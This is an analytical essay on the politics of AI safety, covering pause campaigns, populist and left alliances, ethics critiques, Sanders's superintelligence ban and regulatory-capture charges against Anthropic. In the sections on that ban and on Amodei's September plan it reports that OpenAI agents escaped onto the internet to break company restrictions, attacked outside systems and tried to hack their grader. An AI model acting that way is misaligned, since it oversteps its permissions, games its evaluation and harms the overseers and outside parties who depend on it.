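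Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon told Axios "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Competition also gives companies a reason to avoid failures that customers notice, because a bank won't buy a model that leaks its accounts. But it is a poor safeguard against a small chance of a disaster that would fall mostly on people who never bought anything. The movement's own history is better evidence here than any experiment. The founders of OpenAI and of Anthropic each distrusted a rival, and each group responded by starting a company to compete with it.

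The claim that some failures are permanent is the hardest to test, so Andreessen's complaint that safety advocates offer no testable hypothesis is strongest here. Societies have usually made technologies safer by learning from accidents, as they did with aircraft. Safety advocates reply that people can learn only from accidents they survive. They can also point out that companies already take a smaller irreversible step when they let people download a model, because they can't get every copy back.

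Ball's worry that early rules are hard to undo applies to the last step of the argument, from danger to rules made in advance. A simpler problem is that a law can't specify how to make a very capable system safe if nobody knows how. It can require companies to disclose what they are building and admit outside testers, or it can forbid them to build it.

The probabilities of these steps multiply, so someone who gives each of the first four an even chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up with a risk of catastrophe of about 6%. A year's delay would then save lives on average if it removed about an eighth of that risk, by the arithmetic applied earlier to Andreessen's charge of murder. The even chances are only an illustration. Yudkowsky would put all four much higher, and Andreessen would put the one about training close to zero.

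### Joining the laboratories or stopping them

What safety advocates want from the law depends largely on how bad they think the training problem is. Those who think researchers can solve it in time tend to work at or with the laboratories, and to ask for testing and disclosure laws such as California's SB 53. They argue that only a company at the frontier can do safety research on the most capable models, set standards that its rivals feel pressure to match, and warn the government when something goes wrong. Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon but kept his job, is presumably acting on some version of this argument.

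The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded under another name, wants AI development halted, as do PauseAI, a protest group, and ControlAI, which lobbies legislators. They make no exception for laboratories that worry about safety, whose safety work they think may speed up the race. Paul Christiano, once a prolific poster on LessWrong, helped invent a method of training models on human preferences. The method was meant to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Jacobin makes the same complaint about research into how models work internally, which it says has improved performance without delivering alignment.

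Supporters of a halt need a treaty that the United States and China would both accept and could both verify, because a halt in one country would leave the others free to continue. They also have few protesters. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* reports that just over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington, and that until recently PauseAI was the only group its author knew of that had tried activism.

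ControlAI has done better by asking legislators directly. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, says that others in the field had advised ControlAI to talk about "current issues" instead of extinction. It ignored them, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year and won the support of 112 for its campaign on binding regulation. Supporting a campaign is much easier for a politician than voting for a law that industry opposes, but this support is still evidence against the assumption that legislators will laugh at anyone who mentions extinction.

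Supporters of a halt also doubt, reasonably, that their colleagues are independent. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei and joined the company in January 2025. Justen adds that Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024, and that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, were major early investors. The couple reportedly moved their stake, worth more than $500 million, into a separate nonprofit vehicle in early 2025.

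The safety movement may receive much more money. By Jacobin's count, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave away roughly $840 million in 2025, including nearly $490 million for work on long-term and existential risk. In November 2026 Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that the seven founders had promised to give away 80% of their holdings, a pledge worth $112 billion at that price. That is more than 130 times what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025, though much of it may go to other causes, such as global health.

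The founders can also change their minds, since the pledge isn't binding, and its value moves with the share price (Canelakes, 2026, *Voluntary, revocable*). A former employee recalls that around the end of 2022 a recruiter asked him to make a similar pledge of two-thirds of his equity and told him that all the co-founders had done so (Vendrov, 2026, *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*).

A ban on more advanced AI would presumably wreck that share price. Any nonprofit hoping for a gift therefore has a financial reason to prefer laws that require testing over a halt, whether or not it acts on that reason. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) concludes that "humanists" should lead the opposition instead.

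But the money has not stopped everyone from speaking out. Coxon gave up his equity to leave. The Center for AI Safety had received over $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy by early 2024, yet in November 2026 it organised the MisAnthropic Statement against the company in which Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested.

Fortune (2025) reported Sacks's broader claim that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had turned Americans against AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides Open Philanthropy's grants, so the gap can't show what effect the grants had.

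### The search for allies

For years the movement avoided politics where it could. Its early members feared that publicity would set off a race, and Transformer concedes that Bostrom's bestseller proved them partly right. But it argues that their silence also left room for industry lobbyists and populists. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht thinks a popular campaign would do more harm than good, because it would tie serious organisations to protesters who look like cranks and make genuine public support look bought. By late 2026, AI was in campaign advertisements and on local ballots, and safety advocates had mostly lost the option of keeping it out of public debate. The remaining question was whom to ally with.

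Staying nonpartisan has a practical advantage because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and neither party is likely to have them alone. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* recommends giving each political tribe its own reason to care about AI safety and saying nothing about other issues. It also raises the concern that people already see the cause as left-wing. However, organisations with votes to offer usually want help with their own causes in return, and a group that won't take sides on those causes has little to give them.

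The Center for AI Safety tried a nonpartisan campaign in 2026. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, it incubated and lent money to Humans First, which launched in March with separate coalitions for the left and the right. The idea came partly from Joe Allen, a former editor on Bannon's *War Room*, who never believed the extinction story but thought it could start a movement. By April the group had rebranded as purely conservative under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Kremer said it did so because the two sides' supporters would not trust each other. Allen left, saying he was willing to pursue nonpartisanship even if it was a pipe dream.

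The case for courting the populist right rests on polling. In a 2025 Pew poll, 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, almost the same share as among Democrats. The safety movement could therefore win over Republican voters even though the party's president has sided with the industry. The founder of the group Sapiens First also argues in *A political movement will save us from extinction* that populism is growing anyway and that safety advocates may as well use it.

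Humans First has moved on to opposing data centres, and what its campaign achieves may have little to do with frontier AI. When Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, visited one of the group's protests in New Jersey, the demonstrators it spoke to wanted to stop a data centre from being built and knew little about Humans First beyond its name. A law blocking construction would not require anyone to test an AI model.

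An alliance with the left has a better record. Unions, child-safety groups and populists from both parties helped defeat the moratorium in July 2025. Leicht's *The Flood* fairly summarises the reasoning for the alliance, which is that Democrats will lead on technology regulation and no Democrat can build a majority against labour and child-safety groups.

Leicht thinks it does more harm than good. In mid-2026 Trahan and Obernolte offered a nearly 300-page draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have put the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal law and, in exchange, preempted many other state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to the super PAC network Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that did not mention the draft's safety provisions. One showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht fears that politicians with new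 ideas about AI safety will now keep them to themselves. He admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. His opponents were counting on a better offer, and Trahan's call in November for a law that leaves stricter state rules in place suggests they were at least partly right.

Another weakness of the alliance is that much of the left doesn't accept the argument's first step. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, warns that progressives who dismiss AI as "fancy autocomplete" are losing a public that takes it seriously. These progressives may well vote for rules on AI, but they have no particular reason to care whether the rules cover catastrophic risk.

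The alternative is a deal with the Tech Right. Besides its members' grasp of the technology, Leicht pointed in late 2025 to a standoff between a White House full of accelerationists and a Republican Congress that leaned populist. The two would keep blocking each other, which gave outsiders room to bargain. Replacing the accelerationists would unite the party around people who had so far risked nothing by proposing AI safety bills. Leicht's critics could answer that the movement would be trading away its best asset, the state laws, to people who publicly blame it for a panic. The critics had also just helped to defeat the moratorium, so it wasn't obvious why they should make concessions for peace.

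By mid-2026 Leicht had come to want many separate safety groups, each able to talk to a different part of American politics, rather than the one right ally he had been looking for. He wants these groups ready before Anthropic's employees become rich enough to fund them. He reasons that if safety money is spread across politics, no politician gains much by attacking it. There is a little time to prepare, because many of those employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

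However, separate groups with the same donors may not look separate for long. Humans First had its own name and leaders, and its chairwoman says she had not heard of effective altruism until a few months earlier. Two months after the launch, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether she was the conservative face of a movement that effective altruists had started.

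## The case made by populists and AI ethics researchers

The populist right was objecting to AI companies before Humans First existed, regardless of who thought of the group. In 2025 Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, learned that the proposed moratorium would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed. Paxton, who had been a teacher and school counsellor for more than 20 years, generally favours light regulation, but she did not want companies to "beta-test on our kids", as Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

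### What the populist right objects to

The complaint that chatbots harm children carries weight in Congress partly because bereaved parents have testified there. In September 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine testified about their son Adam, who took his own life at 16. They say a chatbot encouraged him, and they are suing OpenAI for wrongful death. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would give chatbot developers a duty of care. Andreessen thinks existing law can deal with harm from AI, and lawsuits like the Raines' will partly test that.

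Blackburn's draft, *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*, also covers jobs. Its contents list includes a duty to disclose AI's effects on employment. Disclosure would show Congress how many jobs were being lost but would not save any. Some of the anger about jobs predates chatbots. Populists attacked Sriram Krishnan's appointment to the White House as part of a quarrel over H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. According to Woolf, raising the visa fee to $100,000 did not satisfy them.

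The draft would also repeal Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post and what the sites take down. Many conservatives turned against the law because they believed social media companies were using its protection to silence them. Andreessen shares this grievance with the populists, but he concludes that governments shouldn't be trusted to make rules on technology, while they conclude that the companies shouldn't be trusted with the technology. Repeal might disappoint conservatives, since sites would have more reason to delete posts they could be sued over.

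Populists distrust the companies' power more generally. Bannon said it was impossible to let "these tech bros" go a decade without regulation. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, called the moratorium a violation of states' rights and said she had not known it was in the budget bill she voted for. Her states' rights objection is to federal power more than to AI, and it would apply equally to a strict federal law that overrode state laws.

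Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants to give the federal government a great deal of power over AI. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would have the Energy Department test the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour. Developers that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and counts "scheming behavior" by a model as an incident, according to CongressDocket. The U.S. Senate text also calls for options to prevent or manage superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The bill would not itself nationalise anything, but few Republican senators have introduced a bill that names nationalisation as an option.

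The religious objection differs most from the safety movement's. Joe Allen, who helped inspire Humans First, calls trying to build something greater than the human mind one of the "most blasphemous endeavors" a person could undertake. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks "man's place in the cosmos" is the central issue for much of the right. On this view, God made people in his image and nothing should supersede them. Solving alignment would remove Yudkowsky's main reason for wanting a halt, but not Allen's.

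But religious believers don't all want the same thing. In May 2025, a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House that they wanted AI to accelerate "responsibly". One of them, pastor Jeff Grenell, lets his students use AI for outlines but not manuscripts.

Social conservatives have also tried to make the objection in terms that nonbelievers could accept. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* describes a new AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute that draws on the bioethicist Leon Kass's "wisdom of repugnance", the idea that ordinary people's gut reactions are worthy starting points for ethics. They are starting points at best, since many people once felt the same revulsion at in vitro fertilisation and most of them no longer do.

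Compact has a better argument against the libertarians, who want government to leave industry alone because they fear grand schemes to remake society from above. It argues that leaving the AI industry alone also permits such a scheme, because the industry's own leaders say that they may create a "permanent underclass", and some think they are building something that could rule the world. Ball, whose writing prompted the essay, replied that the Industrial Revolution remade the world without most people's consent and still turned out for the better. He conceded that a reasonable person living through it might have opposed it.

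### The populist left and ownership

In September 2026, *The Left Is Right About AI* (Day, 2026) urged readers of The American Conservative not to let polarisation prevent careful thought about AI. The left's populists start by asking who should own the technology, a question most conservatives would rather avoid.

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill in June 2026 to give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. According to Newsday, companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time 50% tax, in stock, into a national wealth fund, and the public would get a say in how those companies were run. Trump and Sam Altman have shown interest in giving the public some stake in AI, though nothing close to half.

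Unions came to the same question through disputes with employers. Actors and screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to stop studios from using AI to undermine their jobs, and unions later backed California's No Robo Bosses Act, a bill on managers' use of AI. The technology journalist Brian Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. In *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy*, Bateman and Merchant (2026) describe a very old power struggle in which bosses use new machines as leverage to "deskill and destabilize" workers. Even a machine that does a job badly can give employers this leverage, because they can threaten to use it when negotiating wages.

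The populist left can argue that ownership matters more than capability, because owners can use even poor AI to cut pay and will keep most of what very good AI earns. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) therefore advises organisers to reject the companies' framing. It treats the "safety" promoted by both OpenAI's allies and Anthropic's as mostly marketing, and calls for campaigns to shift their focus from superintelligence to concentrated wealth. A bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez follows similar reasoning. It would halt new data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the climate, jobs and electricity bills and to share AI companies' wealth, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

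Public ownership would settle who gets the money, but it wouldn't make a model easier to control. It might also make the government less willing to regulate. If the public owned half of a company worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's value when it went public, a safety rule that cut the share price by 10% would cost the public fund $75 billion, and some senator would cite that loss as a reason to oppose the rule.

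### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

By September, Sanders was treating AI's capabilities as an emergency in themselves. He and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* justified the bill by the companies' own conduct. By its account, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had gotten onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Casar complained that the most advanced AI was less regulated than "the average food truck". The statement also quoted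 promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models outpaced their safeguards.

The bill has a ban, a pause and a permit system:

- **Ban.** Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define this as a system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count.
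- **Pause.** Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would stop at once. It could resume when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.
- **Permits.** Developers would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it.

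Wilkins (2026) adds in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that laboratories would have to open their data centres and computer systems to the department's secretary, who could also change the threshold for "advanced" AI. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Employees could be barred from the industry for ten years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

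Counting operations is a fairly practical way to enforce a pause, because very large training runs need data centres that inspectors can find. But the line is low, since outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, slightly above it, and Hawley's threshold is ten times higher. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, which is presumably why the secretary could change the number.

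The definition of superintelligence is harder to apply. Frontier models already match people across a broad range of tasks, so under the sponsors' wording the department might have to start by destroying products that are on sale. Stan describes a higher bar, which is beating people in most domains. It is also unclear how the bill would treat "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons or modify a system's own functions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Casar spoke of a ban on systems with these traits, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Current models can already deceive people, so banning systems with these traits would have a much wider effect than monitoring for them.

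The pause would also depend heavily on the president. A president who disliked AI could prolong it indefinitely by leaving posts in the department empty, while a supporter of AI could quickly fill them with industry allies.

Sanders compares the international side of his plan to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That treaty bound both countries, whereas under Sanders's bill the United States would stop American companies first and seek international agreements afterwards. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the industry, object to a mandatory pause without an international deal.

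Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI did not endorse it, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". A group that exists to warn about AI was therefore more cautious about this bill than the populists were. The Republican Congress was never likely to pass the bill. After the Democrats won the House in November, Wilkins reported that it was gaining support but that moderate Democrats had not committed themselves.

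### The ethics camp and TESCREAL

Many AI ethics researchers would regret seeing the left's best-known politician talk about the end of humanity. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, summarise their complaint as the "distraction argument". On this argument, money, talent and attention are limited, so devoting them to an unlikely and speculative catastrophe takes them away from people AI is hurting now, many of them from marginalised groups, and delays justice for them.

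That is plausible for research grants, since a donor can spend the same money only once. Public attention doesn't seem to work the same way. Cappelletti cites a poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Concern about this present harm rose while talk of extinction was also growing. It might have risen faster without that talk, but the poll is hard to reconcile with the idea that one worry simply drives out the other.

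The camp also argues that talk of extinction flatters the companies by making their products sound extremely powerful. The investor Roger McNamee told Woolf that companies began to talk about the probability of catastrophe because they needed to raise trillions of dollars. The dates don't fit this explanation well, since Yudkowsky was worrying about hostile AI long before companies needed that much money. But the warnings haven't frightened investors, who bought into Anthropic two months after Coxon's resignation.

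In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) denied that AI would exterminate humanity but thought the idea might "help fuel the movement" against big technology companies. Twelve days later, in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, Merchant (2026) was less hopeful, warning that the extinction story was leaving Anthropic and OpenAI well placed to profit.

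Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. They argue that these movements share members, donors and a wish to improve on or replace the human species, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They see accelerationists and safety advocates as part of the same project, since both treat the creation of a godlike machine as the central event of history. Gebru and Torres would rather engineers built systems for defined tasks, which others can test against a stated purpose.

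The critics' history is partly right, as the Extropians mailing list and effective altruists' funding of safety work show. Safety advocates answer that the origin of a belief doesn't show whether it is true. They point out that Hinton and Bengio came to fear AI after careers spent building it, not through a transhumanist mailing list, and that people can object to the death of everyone now alive without a theory about future generations. These replies are effective against the claim that the critique refutes the risk, but they do less to answer the worry that a small network of people with unusual beliefs, a great deal of money and friends inside the laboratories has too much influence. The label is a poor guide to policy, though, because it covers both Verdon and Yudkowsky, who want opposite laws.

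AI ethics and AI safety researchers have more in common than their disputes suggest. Roytburg and Miller note that ethics researchers who study transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability are both trying to find out why a model gives the answers it does. Work on accountability and work on "scalable oversight" both address how people can supervise systems too complex to check by hand. When a system fails, however, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers ask whose interests the objective served. Some engineers complain that calls for "justice" are too vague to build into a model.

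To measure the split, Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within a group, and that about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. However, 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Keywords are a crude test of what someone works on, but if half the regular authors use both vocabularies, the fields are less divided than one would think from the 83% figure. Roytburg and Miller also cite broad support for the 2023 pause letter as common ground, which is odd given how strongly ethics researchers objected to it.

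### Whether the left takes AI seriously

In *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer in February 2026, the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans accused the left of ignoring the technology it claimed to oppose. He quotes passages from *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1* that describe chatbots as merely predicting or rearranging words. The novelist Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Kagan-Kans traces this view to the linguist Emily Bender, who with Gebru and two others published the 2021 paper that described language models as "stochastic parrots". Bender argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn what words mean.

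Kagan-Kans thinks her readers have mistaken a philosophical claim for a measurement of what the systems can do. He compares them to people who dismissed global warming because carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. A true description of how something works can make it sound unimpressive without showing how large its effects will be. He also thinks the left contradicts itself about work by saying both that AI can't do people's jobs and that bosses are about to replace everyone with it.

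That contradiction is less serious than he thinks, because employers do sometimes buy bad machines and dismiss good workers. He is more convincing about the political consequences. If people believe AI is fake, they will simply wait for the bubble to burst, and nobody will prepare for mass unemployment or design a treaty. He exempts politicians such as Sanders, who hear from worried constituents, from this criticism. Compact, from the right, similarly complains that progressive critics offer little substantive account of AI.

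Merchant answered in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He argued that polls show Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions are stopping data centres, and that the public cheered the striking actors and writers. He credited much of this to left-liberal criticism of AI's effects on work, energy use and artists' rights. He suspected that the charge of ignorance was an attempt to change the subject. The website Aftermath took up his point that most of this kind of discussion serves as advertising.

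Kagan-Kans had asked whether the left's writers understood the technology, while Merchant mostly addressed a different question by showing that the left's position was popular. Bracy, who works on the left herself, found Merchant's reply persuasive but still mostly agreed with the critics.

AI's progress since then has counted against the autocomplete view. In the autumn of 2025 *n+1* predicted that improvement would stall. A year later OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science, and in November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had written those proofs down for a model to rearrange. Bender's claim about meaning survives because she made it in a form that no result could contradict. For the same reason, a union can't use it to predict what AI will do to its members' jobs, since a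 machine could take a mathematician's job without understanding the theorems it proves.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for AI because a computer can check a proof but not a nurse's judgement, so these results don't show that most jobs are about to disappear. They also don't weaken the populist left's case about ownership, which becomes more urgent as AI improves. But they make it risky for the left to rely on popularity alone, because whoever drafts a superintelligence ban has to decide which systems it covers.

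## Whether safety warnings are a bid for regulatory capture

AI laws impose costs on the companies whose systems they cover, and accelerationists suspect Anthropic of warning about AI to influence which systems those are. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about his fear of the technology, which he called "more akin to something grown than something made". Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, responded on X. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and calling it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

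In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He based this on his long experience of corporate spin, which is some evidence but can't be checked. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were sincere but thought this made the company hypocritical. In Shapira's view, a worried company that keeps building AI makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it.

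### What the charge implies

Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026 in a form precise enough to test. According to Kahn's (2026) summary in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Sacks claims that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, and that the rules then eliminate competition from start-ups and open models. This combines a claim about what the rules would do with a claim about why Anthropic wants them, and either can be true without the other. A company that sincerely fears AI may still profit from a law that ruins its rivals, and a company that wants to suppress competition may ask for a law that turns out to hurt nobody else.

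The charge draws on a theory from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A favourable rule is worth a great deal to a few companies, which therefore lobby hard for it, while millions of customers each lose too little to notice. Stigler thought industries wanted the state to provide subsidies, help fix prices, hold back substitute products and keep out new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new trunk airline start since 1938.

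Stigler also noticed that small companies often have more influence over regulators than they have in the market. When the government limited oil imports, for instance, small refiners got more than their proportional share of the quotas. AI bills fit this pattern fairly well, since legislators keep exempting small developers.

His theory concerns what a whole industry wants, whereas Sacks accuses one company whose largest competitors have often opposed the same bills. *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a 1983 paper by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, fits the accusation better. It shows that a company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Anthropic already spends heavily on safety, so a law that required every company to do the same might cost it very little.

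Anthropic would ask for rules on frontier AI whether Sacks is right or the company means what it says, so the request itself is weak evidence for either explanation. If Sacks is right, Anthropic should favour expensive duties with few exemptions for small companies, and probably a licensing agency it could hope to influence. If it means what it says, it should favour rules that restrain Anthropic itself and that the government enforces before a disaster rather than afterwards.

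### The record on three state bills

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the best test, because companies had to take positions on actual text.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Those using over 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | As passed, those spending over $100 million on training; as signed, much the same as SB 53 |
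| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it | Criticised the early text, welcomed the signed law |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Welcomed the signed law |
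| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step | Belonged to an alliance that opposed it |
| Google | Opposed it | Left most public criticism to trade groups | Left most public criticism to trade groups |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | Said it risked entrenching the biggest companies | Helped fund a super PAC that targeted its sponsor |

None of these bills required developers to get official approval before releasing a model, which is the kind of requirement Sacks means by a "DMV for AI". A start-up that builds on somebody else's model has no duties under SB 53. A small company that trains its own very large model has some, such as reporting serious incidents, but the heavier ones apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

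Sacks is right that giants can more easily afford compliance. If it took 20 people who each cost $500,000 a year, or $10 million in total, a company just above the SB 53 revenue line would spend 2% of its revenue on them. Anthropic was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, so it would spend about 0.015%, a share 130 times smaller. But 2% is unlikely to stop a company that must already find hundreds of millions of dollars for computing, and companies below the line avoid most of the cost. In August, Amodei similarly told his critics that Anthropic's proposals were meant to slow frontier companies while helping smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it had backed exempted companies with low revenue or low training costs.

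Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 don't fit either explanation well. In July 2024 the company asked California to drop a proposed new agency for frontier models and to punish developers only after a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. A company planning to capture a regulator would be unlikely to ask the state not to create one, though a company that feared an irreversible disaster should have wanted the state to step in earlier. Here Anthropic acted much like any business that wants lighter rules. After the legislature made many of the changes, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

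Sacks's accusation in October 2025 that Clark's company was damaging start-ups fits poorly with Clark's record on the RAISE Act. In June 2025 Clark had complained that the bill's multimillion-dollar fines could endanger smaller companies. One of its sponsors, Andrew Gounardes, replied that he had designed the bill not to apply to them.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is poor evidence of virtue, since the company already published the kind of safety plan the law requires. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published such plans too, so the law gave Anthropic little advantage over them.

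Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which is harder to reconcile with capture. They were at least as able as Anthropic to pay for compliance, and a barrier against newcomers would have protected them just as well. Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI was then trying to catch up. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so its opposition would make sense if the bill hurt them, but an investor might also dislike legal risk for any company it owns. Some opponents made false claims about the bill. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that venture capital firms spread a rumour that SB 1047 would send start-up founders to jail, which the Brookings Institution counted among many "misrepresentations" of the bill.

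Open models offer Sacks better evidence. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models did not cause catastrophes, which is hard for a company that gives its models away to promise. Free models are also the kind of substitute that Stigler expected industries to suppress. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that Anthropic had not signed an industry letter defending distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Three days later, Anthropic published its own position on open models, in which Amodei stressed cyberattacks and the danger of authoritarian governments overtaking the United States. Cheap copies of Claude would threaten Anthropic's income, and powerful models without safeguards might also help criminals, so Anthropic would have reason to take this position whether it was protecting its income or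 trying to prevent harm. Amodei has said that he wants rules that "leave room" for open models, but how much room they left would depend on the details of a bill.

### September 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic mostly asked for disclosure. In January, Amodei still described transparency legislation as the right place to start (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By the end of September, he had asked for much more, and the argument over regulatory capture had moved from state capitols to the White House.

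Jacob Coxon announced on X on Tuesday 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He told Mills that he had been there for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried that it would. Evan Hubinger, the alignment researcher who publicly agreed with him, put the risk above 10% within ten years, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026).

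*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

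His plan had three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Amodei called some of this "legally challenging" and said it would need government support.
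3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

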